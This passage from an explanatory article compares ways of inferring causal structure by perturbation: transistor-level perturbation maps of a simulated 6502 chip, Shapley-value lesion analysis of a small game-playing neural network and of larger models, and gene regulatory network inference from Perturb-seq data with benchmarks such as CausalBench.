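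2. Where several transistors have identical recordings, keep only one.
3. Run the period again, and perturb one transistor at the midpoint.
4. Compare every other transistor with its undisturbed recording, but only over the half-clock that follows the perturbation.
5. Repeat for each remaining transistor, and then for other periods, 320 in all.

The effect of transistor i on transistor j is the average size of the difference between the two recordings of j:

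effect of i on j = average of | xⱼ after do(xᵢ = p) − xⱼ undisturbed |

Here p is the value the experimenter gives to transistor i. If the result is above zero, i counts as a cause of j. The simulator is deterministic, so without a perturbation the two runs would be identical, and any difference between them is an effect of the perturbation. With measurements from a living cell, an analyst would need repeated trials and a cut-off.

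The window is short because a disturbance spreads further downstream over time and can return to the transistor where it started, as it did in the three-variable ring. Stopping after one half-clock excludes most of these indirect effects, but not all, since a disturbance can pass through several transistors within 30 updates. The map therefore shows total effects over a very short time, which Wang and Kording describe as "relatively direct".

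Many transistors switch in perfect unison for a whole period, so step 2 removes the duplicates, usually leaving between 400 and 600 transistors. But two transistors with the same history can still act on different neighbours, and the map then includes the effects of only one of them.

The effects are sparse. In the first period, Wang and Kording found that about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal, which is less than 1%. Most periods had around 200 causal pairs, or fewer than one effect per transistor.

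The map also changes over time. Perturbing transistor 452 at half-clock 960 altered a large part of the chip, because it acts on a transistor wired directly to a clock line. At half-clocks 704 and 832, the same perturbation altered very little. Transistor 134 had no effect on any other at half-clock 960, although wires connect it to its neighbours. This is expected of switches, since pressing one does nothing while another further along the line is open. Wang and Kording attribute the changes partly to the console's graphics chip, which interacts with the processor at regular intervals. They did not record this chip, and they compare it to a hidden common cause. As with the hidden cause added to the ring, comparing two runs keeps the graphics chip from producing false effects, but it can still change which connections are active.

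However, the effects of transistors 452 and 3355 looked similar across games. This more local measurement suggests that all three games use the same underlying structure, although the lesions had appeared to divide transistors by game.

### Learning to predict the effects

Wang and Kording wanted to know whether a model could learn to predict these effects from passive recordings. They trained a transformer on data from the chip running Donkey Kong, using pairs of transistors from one half of the chip. The input was recordings of both transistors without any perturbation, and the label was whether perturbing the first had changed the second. They then tested the model on transistors from the other half, in five periods left out of the training data.

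They report two scores, each with a maximum of 1. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen causal pair above a randomly chosen non-causal one. AUPRC is the average share of flagged pairs that are causal as the method flags more pairs, starting with those it is most confident about. The difference matters when causes are rare. Suppose a method finds 240 of the 300 causal pairs in the first period and wrongly flags 3% of the other 35,700. Its false alarm rate is low, but it has still raised 1,071 false alarms, so only 18% of the pairs it flags are causal.

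| Method | AUROC, Donkey Kong | AUPRC, Donkey Kong | AUPRC, Pitfall | AUPRC, Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Mutual information | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Granger causality | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Trained transformer | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Mutual information measures statistical dependence of any shape, while VAR-LiNGAM assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian noise. Granger causality uses the order of events, but it did no better than plain correlation on Donkey Kong. The transformer apparently learned to use that order. When Wang and Kording shifted the recording of an affected transistor one half-clock earlier, so that the effect came before its cause, the model no longer classified the pair as causal. The transformer kept its lead on two games that were not in its training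 data.

This is good evidence that passive recordings of the chip contain much more causal information than standard methods extract, but weaker evidence that such a model could replace perturbation experiments. The transformer learned from perturbations of hundreds of transistors in each of many periods, and its AUPRC was only about 0.25 when its training data came from a single period. The standard methods had no such training, and Wang and Kording tested only versions that analyze two transistors at a time, because the others were too slow. In their similar test on simulated brain scans, the trained model mostly scored between 0.7 and 0.99, but only 0.31 to 0.41 on three simulations whose dynamics differed from its training data. An older method did better on two of those three.

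The perturbation map served as the ground truth for all these scores. That is reasonable for evaluating methods that use only passive recordings, but nobody has checked the map against an independent list of directed connections.

### Effects and computations

Even a perfect map of which parts affect which would not explain what the chip computes. Engineers build the chip from logic gates, which are small groups of transistors. Three common kinds each have two inputs, A and B, and one output. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. All three have the same causal graph, because A and B both affect the output, but they differ in which values of B allow a change in A to change the output.

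| Gate | Flip A while B is 0 | Flip A while B is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AND | output stays at 0 | output changes |
| OR | output changes | output stays at 1 |
| XOR | output changes | output changes |

An experimenter can miss the connection by perturbing A at only one moment. Pooling results from many moments will reveal it but lose the information that distinguishes the gates. To identify the gate, the experimenter has to set both inputs to each combination of values and record the output. *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a NeuWrite West blog post about the lesion study, suggests extending this approach to larger units by learning how one transistor works, then a handful that form a gate, then a circuit such as an adder, and finally using the wiring list to put the modules together.

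Recording inputs and outputs is no longer enough at the level of the adder, because someone could tabulate them all without realising that the voltages stand for binary numbers. A one-bit adder takes two digits and a carry from the previous column, and produces a sum digit and a new carry. Jonas and Kording say that if they had known to expect adders, they could have searched for them. They would count the processor as understood when they could describe how it fetches an instruction, decodes it and directs numbers through its registers and arithmetic circuits, and knowing where a function is located is only a first step towards that.

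Researchers who study neural networks have the same problem. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) criticises many studies for treating the discovery of components that affect a behaviour as an explanation of how the network produces it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a component's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (what it does). They recommend first stating the supposed operation, then deriving what should and should not change under intervention. For example, if a transistor passes the carry to the next column, forcing a carry should add one to that column and leave the current digit unchanged. A transistor that merely powers the adder would fail this test, although disabling either transistor might stop the same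 games.

### Whether the chip is a fair stand-in for a brain

Jonas and Kording concede many differences between chips and brains. Neurons are noisy and analogue, they work in parallel on a far greater scale, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. The brain evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. They argue that most of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has one type of transistor, it behaves identically on every run, and an experimenter can control all of it. They see little reason to trust a method on a brain if it can't make sense of the chip.

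NeuWrite West objects that a damaged chip either crashes or runs, whereas damage to a brain tends to alter behaviour by degrees. When Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed small groups of neurons in zebrafish larvae, some fish swam less vigorously, as expected, but others swam more often after losing cells in an area thought to be important for swimming. Such graded results contain more information than a list of which games start. Part of the contrast comes from the choice of measurement, though, since Jonas and Kording recorded only whether a first frame appeared. They also point out that losing a single neuron can have marked effects in worms and flies, and that larger brains add a complication because other regions can take over from damaged ones.

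Another difference is that a processor keeps its program in separate memory, and it's unclear whether brains have any comparable division. Lesions to the processor could never explain Donkey Kong, because the game's rules are stored in that memory. But Jonas and Kording were looking for registers and adders rather than an explanation of the game. Registers and adders are in the hardware whatever program it runs, and their methods didn't find those either.

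The objection that brains may have no such parts to find is harder to answer. NeuWrite West doubts that anyone knows what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy of modules can describe it. Jonas and Kording accept that brain regions may be more strongly modular than the chip's regions, but they warn that this could be an illusion, given how varied the cells within one region are. Their argument from the easier case is strongest against methods meant for any complex system, and weaker against a method that relies on something brains have and chips lack, such as graded responses to damage. They recommend trying new methods on processors first, much as interpretability researchers now test theirs on neural networks with planted circuits.

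## A small game-playing network lesioned part by part and in combination

Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time, which cannot reveal a part that matters only when another has failed. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) lesioned a much smaller system one part at a time and then in combinations, and the two approaches identified different parts as most important.

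Fakhar and Hilgetag studied an artificial neural network that plays Space Invaders, a game in which the player's gun shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. The network has 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve input neurons, labelled with negative numbers, receive a compressed version of two game frames. Six output neurons, one for each possible action, compete to determine the next action. An evolutionary algorithm produced the wiring by randomly adding and removing neurons and connections and breeding from the highest-scoring networks. Fakhar and Hilgetag then froze the network so it could not adapt to damage.

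The network plays poorly, with a mean score of 337, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. But it did learn something, since its score fell to 175 when it received noise instead of the game, and to 129 when Fakhar and Hilgetag shuffled its weights.

They lesioned a connection by making it pass on zero, and a neuron by doing the same to all its incoming and outgoing connections. They measured the effect of each single lesion over 512 trials of 16 games.

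### The puzzle of neuron 0

Silencing input neuron −1 or −9 lowered the score considerably. Silencing neuron −5 or neuron 4 raised it, and silencing most of the others, including neuron 0, made little difference. Of the 51 connections, cutting the one from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage. Silencing neuron 0 removes that connection and ten others, yet it did less harm than cutting that connection alone.

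The neurons' recorded activity explains why. Neuron 0 stands for "no action". Input −4 strongly excites it, but its connection to itself inhibits it, which normally lets another action win. Without this self-inhibition, input −4 drives neuron 0 until it beats neuron 4, one of the network's most frequent choices, and the gun stays still under fire. If the experimenter also cuts the connection from −4, the self-inhibition is no longer necessary and play recovers; silencing neuron 0 cuts both connections at once.

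We can reduce this to two parts, the connection from −4 ("B") and the self-inhibition ("C"), and score performance as 1 for normal play and 0 for a gun that sits still.

| Parts in place | Performance |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| B only | 0 |
| C only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

Removing C from the intact system lowers performance from 1 to 0, while removing B changes nothing. C is essential only because B is there, but no single lesion can show this, so B looks irrelevant.

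### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of joint work fairly among the people who did it. Multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA), which Hilgetag helped to develop in the 2000s, applies his idea to lesions. Imagine a system with all its parts removed. Put the parts back one by one in a random order, and record how much performance changes as each one returns. A part's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

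φᵢ = (1/n!) × sum over all orders R of [ v(Sᵢ(R) with i added) − v(Sᵢ(R)) ]

Here n is the number of parts, v(S) is the performance when only the parts in S are in place, and Sᵢ(R) is the set of parts that come before i in order R.

Two parts can be restored in only two orders. If B returns first, it takes performance from 1 to 0, and C then brings it back to 1, so the changes are −1 for B and +1 for C. If C returns first, neither part changes anything. The averages are −½ for B and +½ for C.

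According to Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, the Shapley value is the only method of division that has all four of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the values of all the parts add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** parts that make the same difference in every combination get the same value.
- **Dummy player:** a part that never makes any difference gets zero.
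- **Additivity:** if a performance measure is the sum of two others, a part's value is the sum of its values on those two.

The values add up to the performance with every part in place minus the performance with none. In the example, this is 1 − 1 = 0, which matches −½ + ½. Fakhar and Hilgetag say the values in their network add up to its full score of 337, which is right only if the network scores zero with every part removed.

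Testing every combination was impractical because 19 neurons have 524,288 combinations and 51 connections have more than two quadrillion. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead sampled 1,000 random orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections. Each order contributed one combination per part, for a total of around 70,000, and the network played 16 games with each combination. They found that sampling more orders gave consistent values.

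Among the connections, neuron 0's self-inhibition got the highest value and the connection from −4 to 0 got a large negative one, as in the two-part example. Among the neurons, neuron 0 moved from near the bottom of the single-lesion ranking to the top. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute this to its self-inhibition too, but that explanation is less convincing. When they lesioned whole neurons, neuron 0 either kept its self-inhibition or lost all its connections, so it never ran without it. Its high value must reflect other combinations.

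### Backups, partners and the Sprague effect

Single lesions also fail when parts are redundant. Suppose D and E can each do a job alone, so performance is 0 with neither and 1 otherwise. Removing either one changes nothing, so single lesions give both a score of zero. In the Shapley calculation, whichever is restored first raises performance by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½ when averaged over both orders. With ten interchangeable parts, each would get only 1/10, so parts that do a vital job can still rank low if they have many backups. Language models also have backup parts that compensate when others are removed, which is known as self-repair.

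Suppose F and G are both needed. Each again gets ½, so the Shapley value doesn't show whether two parts are both needed or back each other up. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore calculate an interaction for each pair. They treat the two parts as a single unit and find its Shapley value, then subtract the value each part has while the other is lesioned. A positive result means the parts contribute more together than separately, and a negative result means their contributions overlap.

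| System | Performance with neither, first only, second only, both | Loss from removing first, second | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and E, either is enough | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | −1 |
| F and G, both needed | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | +1 |
| B and C, C restrains B | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | −½, ½ | +1 |

In a two-part system, each part's Shapley value is its effect when added alone plus half the interaction. This is −1 + ½ for B and 1 − ½ for D.

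Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated the interaction between every pair of connections in the game-playing network. The strongest positive interaction was between neuron 0's self-inhibition and its input from −4.

This pair also reproduces the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion restores the function lost to the first. The effect is named after J. M. Sprague, who in 1966 studied visually guided behaviour in cats with lesions to the cortex and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure. One theory is that the first lesion upsets a balance between two competing regions and the second restores it. The game-playing network shows that such competition is enough to produce the effect without healing or relearning. A living brain may also use mechanisms that the network lacks.

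Fakhar and Hilgetag's formal definition is stricter than the everyday description because it requires one part to do harm while the other is lesioned and some good while the other is intact. B narrowly fails this, because it contributes −1 without C and 0 with it. They found a handful of qualifying pairs in the network, but the count is uncertain. To save computing time, they sampled 100 orders for the interactions instead of 1,000, and they considered only pairs whose interaction was more than two standard deviations from the average, a threshold they call arbitrary.

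Double lesions would have been enough to find the key pair. The 51 connections form 1,275 pairs, and lesioning the right pair would have revealed the restraint directly. The larger sample of combinations also covers interactions among three or more parts, but the Shapley value merges these into one number per part.

### What a Shapley value leaves out

C and D both have a Shapley value of ½, although C restrains another part and D does a job itself. The value measures how much a part contributes to behaviour, not which parts it acts on. Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge this. They used MSA to suggest where to look, then explained neuron 0 by examining the wiring diagram and the recorded activity.

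A negative value also doesn't necessarily mean that removing the part from the intact system would help. Fakhar and Hilgetag interpret a negative value as the amount by which a part holds the network back on average. B has a value of −½, yet removing it from the intact system improves nothing.

A neuron's Shapley value averages over many network states that never occur in normal running. The neuron comes last in only one order in 19, so its effect with every other neuron in place gets only 1/19 of the weight. On average, half of the other neurons are missing. A few well-chosen single and double lesions may be more relevant to what a part does in the working network than an average over thousands of heavily damaged ones.

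Fakhar and Hilgetag knew all of the network's wiring, but they had no independent list of each part's true contribution against which to check the claim that single lesions give "biased" results. The recorded activity supports their account of neuron 0 and its two connections. For the rest of the ranking, calling single lesions biased assumes that the Shapley value is the right standard. In their data, single lesions that changed the correlations between neurons more also lowered the score more, but the size of these changes was unrelated to the Shapley values. Fakhar and Hilgetag see the agreement between correlation changes and score drops as falsely reassuring about single lesions. It could equally mean that single lesions describe the nearly intact network, and Shapley values describe something else.

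The result also depends on how the experimenter removes a part. Suppose a component always outputs 5 and later layers rely on that constant. Setting its output to zero could severely impair the network and give the component a high value. Setting it to its average, which is also 5, would change nothing and give the component a value of zero. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) use the average for this reason in *Neuron Shapley*, whereas Fakhar and Hilgetag use zero.

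In patients, researchers cannot choose which combinations of regions are damaged. Toba, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, apply MSA to movement problems after strokes, which do not damage regions at random. If two regions are nearly always damaged together, the data contain little information about which one matters. The same problem arises in the three-variable ring when variables are hard to move separately.

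### Influence between parts

MSA can also measure how parts affect one another if the outcome is one part's activity instead of the game score. Fakhar, Hadaeghi and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*, did this in simulations of the human brain. Their main model has 219 regions, with connection strengths taken from brain scans, and each region responds linearly to its inputs. They took each region in turn as the target, lesioned combinations of the others, and tracked the target's activity. Covering all 219 targets took about 480 million simulated lesions.

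Many regions influenced others to which they had no direct connection, so the map shows total effects rather than wiring. ICNS Hamburg's *A Game Theoretical Framework for Quantifying Causes in Neural Networks*, a talk about a sparsely connected artificial network, describes an extreme case in which every neuron could influence the others. In such a network, learning that one neuron affects another is uninformative unless we also know by how much. In the brain model, influence between directly connected regions had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the connection. The main exceptions were hubs with weak direct connections to each other, which influenced each other strongly through many parallel routes.

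A short formula explains 99.7% of the map's variance. It multiplies (I − αW)⁻¹ by its own transpose, where W is the matrix of connection strengths and α is a single number, fitted to the map, that controls how quickly signals fade. The inverse has the same form as the matrix that turned direct effects into total effects in the three-variable ring. For this linear model with known wiring, hundreds of millions of lesions revealed little beyond what matrix algebra could show. But the formula can't replace lesioning in general. In a model of the mouse brain, which has one-way connections, its correlation with the influence map was only 0.21.

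In an earlier study from the same group, *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) compared neurons' activity with their contributions to a network's output. They trained a network with 36 internal neurons to continue a chaotic sequence of numbers, and calculated each neuron's Shapley value for the output at every time step. One neuron's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet it contributed heavily to the output. The output layer multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, and a lesion also changes what the other neurons do, so a recording of one neuron is a poor guide to its contribution. They also point out that a neuron's rank may depend on whether one measures its contribution to the output itself or to a score of the output's quality.

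### Larger networks

The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so studies of larger networks depend on shortcuts. Ghorbani and Zou calculated Shapley values for 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier. A filter is a unit that responds to one pattern wherever it appears in an image. They removed filters one at a time in random orders and stopped measuring once accuracy had collapsed, counting further changes as zero. They also stopped sampling filters that were clearly inside or outside the top 100. Each shortcut cut the work about tenfold.

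A direct test supported the ranking. Removing the top 10 filters reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also found that disabling a few filters in a separate network, which judged gender from photographs of faces, reduced its bias against black women with little loss of overall accuracy.

Researchers have used the same approach on transformers. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) calculated Shapley values for attention heads in multilingual models and improved performance across languages by removing some heads. Dixit and colleagues analysed Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight "experts", which are alternative blocks of neurons, and sends each token to two of them. Estimating the experts' Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of all 256 took almost nine days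 on one graphics processor.

Dixit and colleagues ranked the experts by their contribution to simple arithmetic, then tested the ranking on school maths problems, of which the intact model solved about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-ranked one did about as much damage. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. The ranking is therefore useful for deciding what to prune, but Dixit and colleagues say it doesn't explain how an expert works. They also found that weights alone don't always give such a ranking. In a small digit classifier trained without a penalty on large weights, the size of a neuron's weights had almost no correlation with its Shapley value when the network had only about as many neurons as it needed.

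Two methods from 2026 avoid most of the computation in different ways. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the importance of a single attention head among its three inputs: the queries and keys, which determine how much weight each token gets, and the values, which determine what information the head passes on. The method deletes nothing and instead takes each input from either the original prompt or a contrasting one. Three inputs have only eight combinations, so sampling is unnecessary. Some of these combinations are still unnatural, because a head never normally compares queries from one prompt with keys from another.

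*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) calculates approximate Shapley values for attention heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama without lesioning them. It gives each head its own score plus half of its interactions with every other head, and ignores larger groups. The scores come from how unpredictable the heads' attention patterns were on 500 maths problems, so the values describe variation and overlap in passive recordings. The method removes heads only after calculating these values, choosing those with the lowest.

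## Gene networks inferred from switching genes off

Fakhar and Hilgetag could check their lesion results against a complete wiring diagram. Nobody has one for the genes of a human cell, where "wiring" means which genes regulate which others. A gene is active when the cell copies it into RNA, usually to make a protein, and some proteins raise or lower the activity of other genes. An arrow from gene A to gene B in a gene regulatory network stands for all of these steps.

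Perturb-seq is a technique for switching off many genes in one experiment and measuring how the others respond. Yao, Binan and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable genetic screening for regulatory circuits using compressed Perturb-seq*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers give a large pool of cells a mixture of guide RNAs, short molecules that each match one gene. Most cells take up just one.
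2. The guide leads a CRISPR protein to its gene. One version of the protein cuts the gene and disables it (a knock-out). Another, CRISPR interference, reduces how much RNA the cell makes from it (a knock-down).
3. A machine puts each cell in its own droplet. Sequencing then identifies the guide and counts the RNA molecules from about 20,000 genes.
4. The analyst compares cells that received a guide against gene A with cells whose guides target nothing.

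Wang and Kording could run their simulated chip with and without a perturbation, but sequencing destroys the cell, so analysts have to compare groups of cells instead. Cells receive guides at random, so the groups should be alike in other respects, as in a randomised trial. *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (2025) reports an average of 141 cells per gene in one large screen of K562 cells, a human leukaemia line.

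### Where cells strain the assumptions

Feedback loops are common in gene regulation, but many methods can't represent them. Knock-downs are also often incomplete. CRISPR interference can leave a gene with some activity, which may still respond to the gene's own regulators, so the intervention lowers the activity without fully clamping it at zero.

*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) kept only perturbations that reduced the target gene's activity by at least 30%, where this was measurable. It also discarded cells in which the target was more active than in the least active tenth of unperturbed cells. This removes failed knock-downs but may weaken the randomisation. A cell can have a low count for the target for other reasons, such as its stage in the cell cycle, and these may affect other genes too.

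The cell cycle is also a hidden common cause when nobody records it. Assigning guides at random keeps it from distorting the average effect of A on B, but it can still mislead methods that rely on correlations between unperturbed genes. Sequencing also misses many RNA molecules, so a count of zero can mean either that a gene is inactive or that its RNA went undetected, and data with many zeros fit a bell curve poorly.

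### Four ways to draw the arrows

Mean difference, the simplest method, compares the average activity of gene j in unperturbed cells with its average in cells that received a guide against gene i. The analyst ranks all pairs by the size of this difference and draws an arrow for each of the top pairs, perhaps the first 1,000. The method works despite loops and unusual noise, but it estimates total effects and treats them as direct.

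GIES (greedy interventional equivalence search) looks for a graph that explains all the cells together. It adds and removes connections as long as this improves a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra connections. If A acts on C only through B, GIES can leave out a direct connection from A to C, because B already accounts for C's response. It assumes there are no loops or hidden common causes and that the noise follows a bell curve.

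DCDI (differentiable causal discovery from interventional data) replaces this step-by-step search with continuous optimisation. Neural networks predict each gene's activity from the others, and training adjusts all possible connections at once, under a constraint that removes loops from the graph. The effects can be nonlinear, and the analyst can choose another noise distribution. But DCDI still assumes that there are no loops or hidden common causes.

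Inspre (inverse sparse regression) is closest to the exact inversion that solved the three-variable ring. Brown, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on the regulatory network*, first estimate the total effect of every gene on every other. With hundreds of genes, the estimated matrix R̂ is noisy and may have no inverse, or one that magnifies the noise. They therefore look for two matrices, U and V, that are exact inverses of each other and make this quantity as small as possible:

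½ × sum of [wᵢⱼ (R̂ᵢⱼ − Uᵢⱼ)]² + λ × sum of |Vᵢⱼ| for i ≠ j

U is a corrected table of responses, and the analyst rescales V to get the direct effects, just as with R⁻¹ in the ring. The first term keeps U close to the measurements, giving uncertain measurements a smaller weight w. The second term is a sparsity penalty on every connection, and λ sets its size.

In the ring, misreading one response as 0.45 instead of 0.4 created a false connection. If U keeps the misreading, the first term is zero and the off-diagonal entries of V add up to 2.35 in absolute value. If U has the correct 0.4, the first term rises to ½ × 0.05² = 0.00125 and the sum falls to 2.25. With all weights at 1, the correct table therefore has a lower total than the misread one once λ exceeds about 0.012. A large λ also shrinks or removes real connections, especially weak ones.

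| Method | Allows loops | Allows hidden common causes | Separates direct from indirect effects | Must perturb every gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | yes | yes | no | no, but draws arrows only from perturbed genes |
| GIES | no | no | yes | no |
| DCDI | no | no | yes | no |
| Inspre | yes | yes | yes, if effects are linear | yes |

### What inspre found on 788 genes

In simulations with 50 variables, loops and hidden common causes, inspre beat six other methods by a wide margin. It ran in seconds, while comparable methods took up to ten hours. The simulations favoured inspre because they used the same linear model it assumes. When effects were small and perturbations weak, inspre missed many connections, though most of those it reported were real.

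Brown, Morris and colleagues then applied inspre to data from K562 cells in a screen that Replogle and colleagues published in 2022. They chose 788 genes with effective guides and at least 50 cells each. Of the 620,156 ordered pairs of genes, 131,155 (21%) showed a significant total effect. The inferred network had only 10,423 connections (1.7% of the possible ones), which suggests that most of the effects were indirect.

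A path connected 31% of the pairs, typically in about three steps. The shortest path usually explained little of the total effect (the median share was 11%), because many parallel paths contributed. In 4,183 pairs, the shortest path had a larger effect than all paths together, so other paths must have partly cancelled it. These pairs make up about 3% of those with a significant effect, but this count would miss any pair whose paths cancelled enough to leave no significant effect.

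They also looked for genes that mainly influence one class of blood trait, such as platelet or red blood cell traits, but found none. Each gene's effects on the trait-related genes were nearly identical across classes. A later version of the study, *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure* (Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues, 2025), describes the network as small-world, meaning that most genes are a few steps apart, and scale-free, meaning that a few genes have far more connections than the rest.

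One of inspre's main strengths is that it can infer networks with loops, but Brown, Morris and colleagues imposed an approximate ban on loops in their 2023 analysis of K562 cells because it helped the calculation converge. The number of connections also depends on λ and on their decision to delete any connection weaker than 0.015. They warn that strongly suppressing a gene may change the cell's state and, with it, the cell's wiring, in which case the perturbed cells would not all share one network.

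### CausalBench and its contest

Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues built CausalBench to compare methods on data from real cells. It uses two datasets from the same 2022 publication, each with about 163,000 cells. Researchers had knocked down 622 genes, one at a time, in K562 cells and 383 in RPE1, a cell line from the retina. CausalBench holds out 20% of the cells for two scores that can be computed without knowing the true network.

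The mean Wasserstein distance scores the arrows that a method draws. For an arrow from A to B, it measures how far the distribution of B's activity moves when A is perturbed. If B's activity shifted by 0.3 in every cell, the distance would be 0.3. The score is the average distance over all the arrows, and higher is better.

To estimate the false omission rate, Chevalley and colleagues sample pairs of genes, A and B, with no path from A to B in the predicted graph, and test whether perturbing A changed B anyway. The rate is the share of these pairs with a significant change, so lower is better. Because the test uses a 5% threshold, even a perfect graph would score about 5%.

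Eight methods used only unperturbed cells, and four also used perturbed cells. The four did no better than the eight, although interventions should in theory make the graph easier to identify. For example, GIES didn't beat GES, which is the same search without interventions. GRNBoost, which ranks genes by how well they predict one another's activity, did well mainly because it missed few interactions, though many of the arrows in its graph were wrong.

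The perturbations may still have contained useful information. Most methods couldn't handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues split the genes into groups, ran the method on each group and combined the results. A gene in one group can then be a hidden common cause of two genes in another, which violates an assumption of GIES and DCDI.

A contest in 2023 invited entrants to make better use of the perturbations. Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023), in *The CausalBench challenge*, report these results for K562 cells, using either a quarter of the perturbation data or all of it:

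| Method | Mean Wasserstein distance, 25% | Mean Wasserstein distance, 100% | False omission rate, 25% | False omission rate, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, top 1,000 | 0.401 | 0.590 | 0.177 | 0.170 |
| Guanlab, top 1,000 | 0.354 | 0.495 | 0.179 | 0.170 |
| BetterBoost | 0.345 | 0.447 | 0.183 | 0.165 |
| SparseRC | 0.291 | 0.357 | 0.164 | 0.165 |
| DCDI, bell-curve noise | 0.175 | 0.183 | 0.177 | 0.182 |
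| GIES | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.179 | 0.183 |

The top four rows are contest entries. Their arrows clearly improved with more perturbations, while those of DCDI and GIES hardly changed. Guanlab trained a decision-tree model to recognise promising gene pairs. BetterBoost ranked pairs by a statistical test of whether the perturbation shifted the target, and used GRNBoost's scores to break ties. SparseRC fitted a linear graph without loops, assuming that only a few genes set off the activity of the rest. Other entrants tried to tune DCDI and gained little, so poor settings probably don't explain its weak results.

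### Scoring without a true network

The leading entries did well partly because they select pairs by almost the same quantity that the score measures. Mean difference picks the pairs with the largest total effects in one set of cells, and the Wasserstein distance measures total effects in other cells with the same perturbations. The true wiring can score lower than a list with a false arrow, as it does in the three-variable ring when the connection from x₁ to x₂ is only 0.3. The responses for the three real connections then average 0.53, while the three largest responses, which include the indirect effect of x₂ on x₁, average 0.57.

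Chevalley and colleagues acknowledge that neither score separates direct from indirect effects, though they expect direct effects to be generally stronger. A drug developer can still use the scores to see which method finds large effects, and that may be all the developer needs. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports a better false omission rate when the data included a model's predictions for perturbations that nobody had performed. This is also evidence about which genes respond, but it doesn't show whether the effects are direct or pass through other genes.

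Databases provide a check from outside the experiment, but they often record something other than causal effects. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) uses a list of where regulatory proteins attach to DNA, with 504 connections among 200 genes, but warns that attachment doesn't establish an effect on the gene's activity. Missing entries are also hard to interpret, since researchers have studied some genes far more than others. STRING, a database of protein interactions that CausalBench uses, draws partly on which genes tend to be active together. A method that detects only correlation can therefore score well against it. The contest organisers suspect that this happened with CATRAN, an entry that scored well against the databases but improved little with additional perturbations.

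Another approach is to score a model's predictions for cells left out of its training data. Sethuraman and Fekri did this with melanoma cells, holding back a tenth of the data. Their model, which allows loops and hidden common causes, outperformed the alternatives in all three conditions under which the cells grew. They take this as a sign that hidden common causes are prevalent, but the model could also have done better because it described the noise better. Two newer methods, *SCOUT* (2026) and *PACER* (2026), are tested on the same cells with a harder task, predicting the results of perturbations that were absent from training. Even success at this task wouldn't determine the wiring, because different graphs can predict the same responses, as two graphs did in the ring whenever x₂ wasn't clamped.

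### Six methods on simulated and real cells

Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tested methods first on simulated cells with known networks and then on real cells. They chose GIES, DCDI, mean difference, GRNBoost2 (a faster relative of GRNBoost), AVICI and Bicycle, but not inspre. AVICI is a neural network trained on simulated systems with known graphs, much as Wang and Kording trained their transformer on the chip. Bicycle allows loops and works directly with RNA counts; they used it only on real cells.

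Their main score combines precision, the share of predicted connections that are real, with recall, the share of real connections that a method finds:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The score gives precision more weight than recall. A method with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.71, while one with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8 scores 0.54.

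The smaller simulation had 10 genes with five connections between them. Sprengel and Velten knocked down each gene in turn and at first gave the methods RNA concentrations without measurement noise.

| Method | F₀.₅ on 10 genes (± standard error) | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| AVICI | 0.92 ± 0.09 | misses some real connections |
| DCDI | 0.90 ± 0.10 | did not finish with more than 50 genes |
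| Mean difference | 0.80 ± 0.12 | adds arrows for indirect effects |
| GIES | 0.76 ± 0.13 | gets much worse on larger networks |
| GRNBoost2 | 0.53 ± 0.07 | reverses many arrows |

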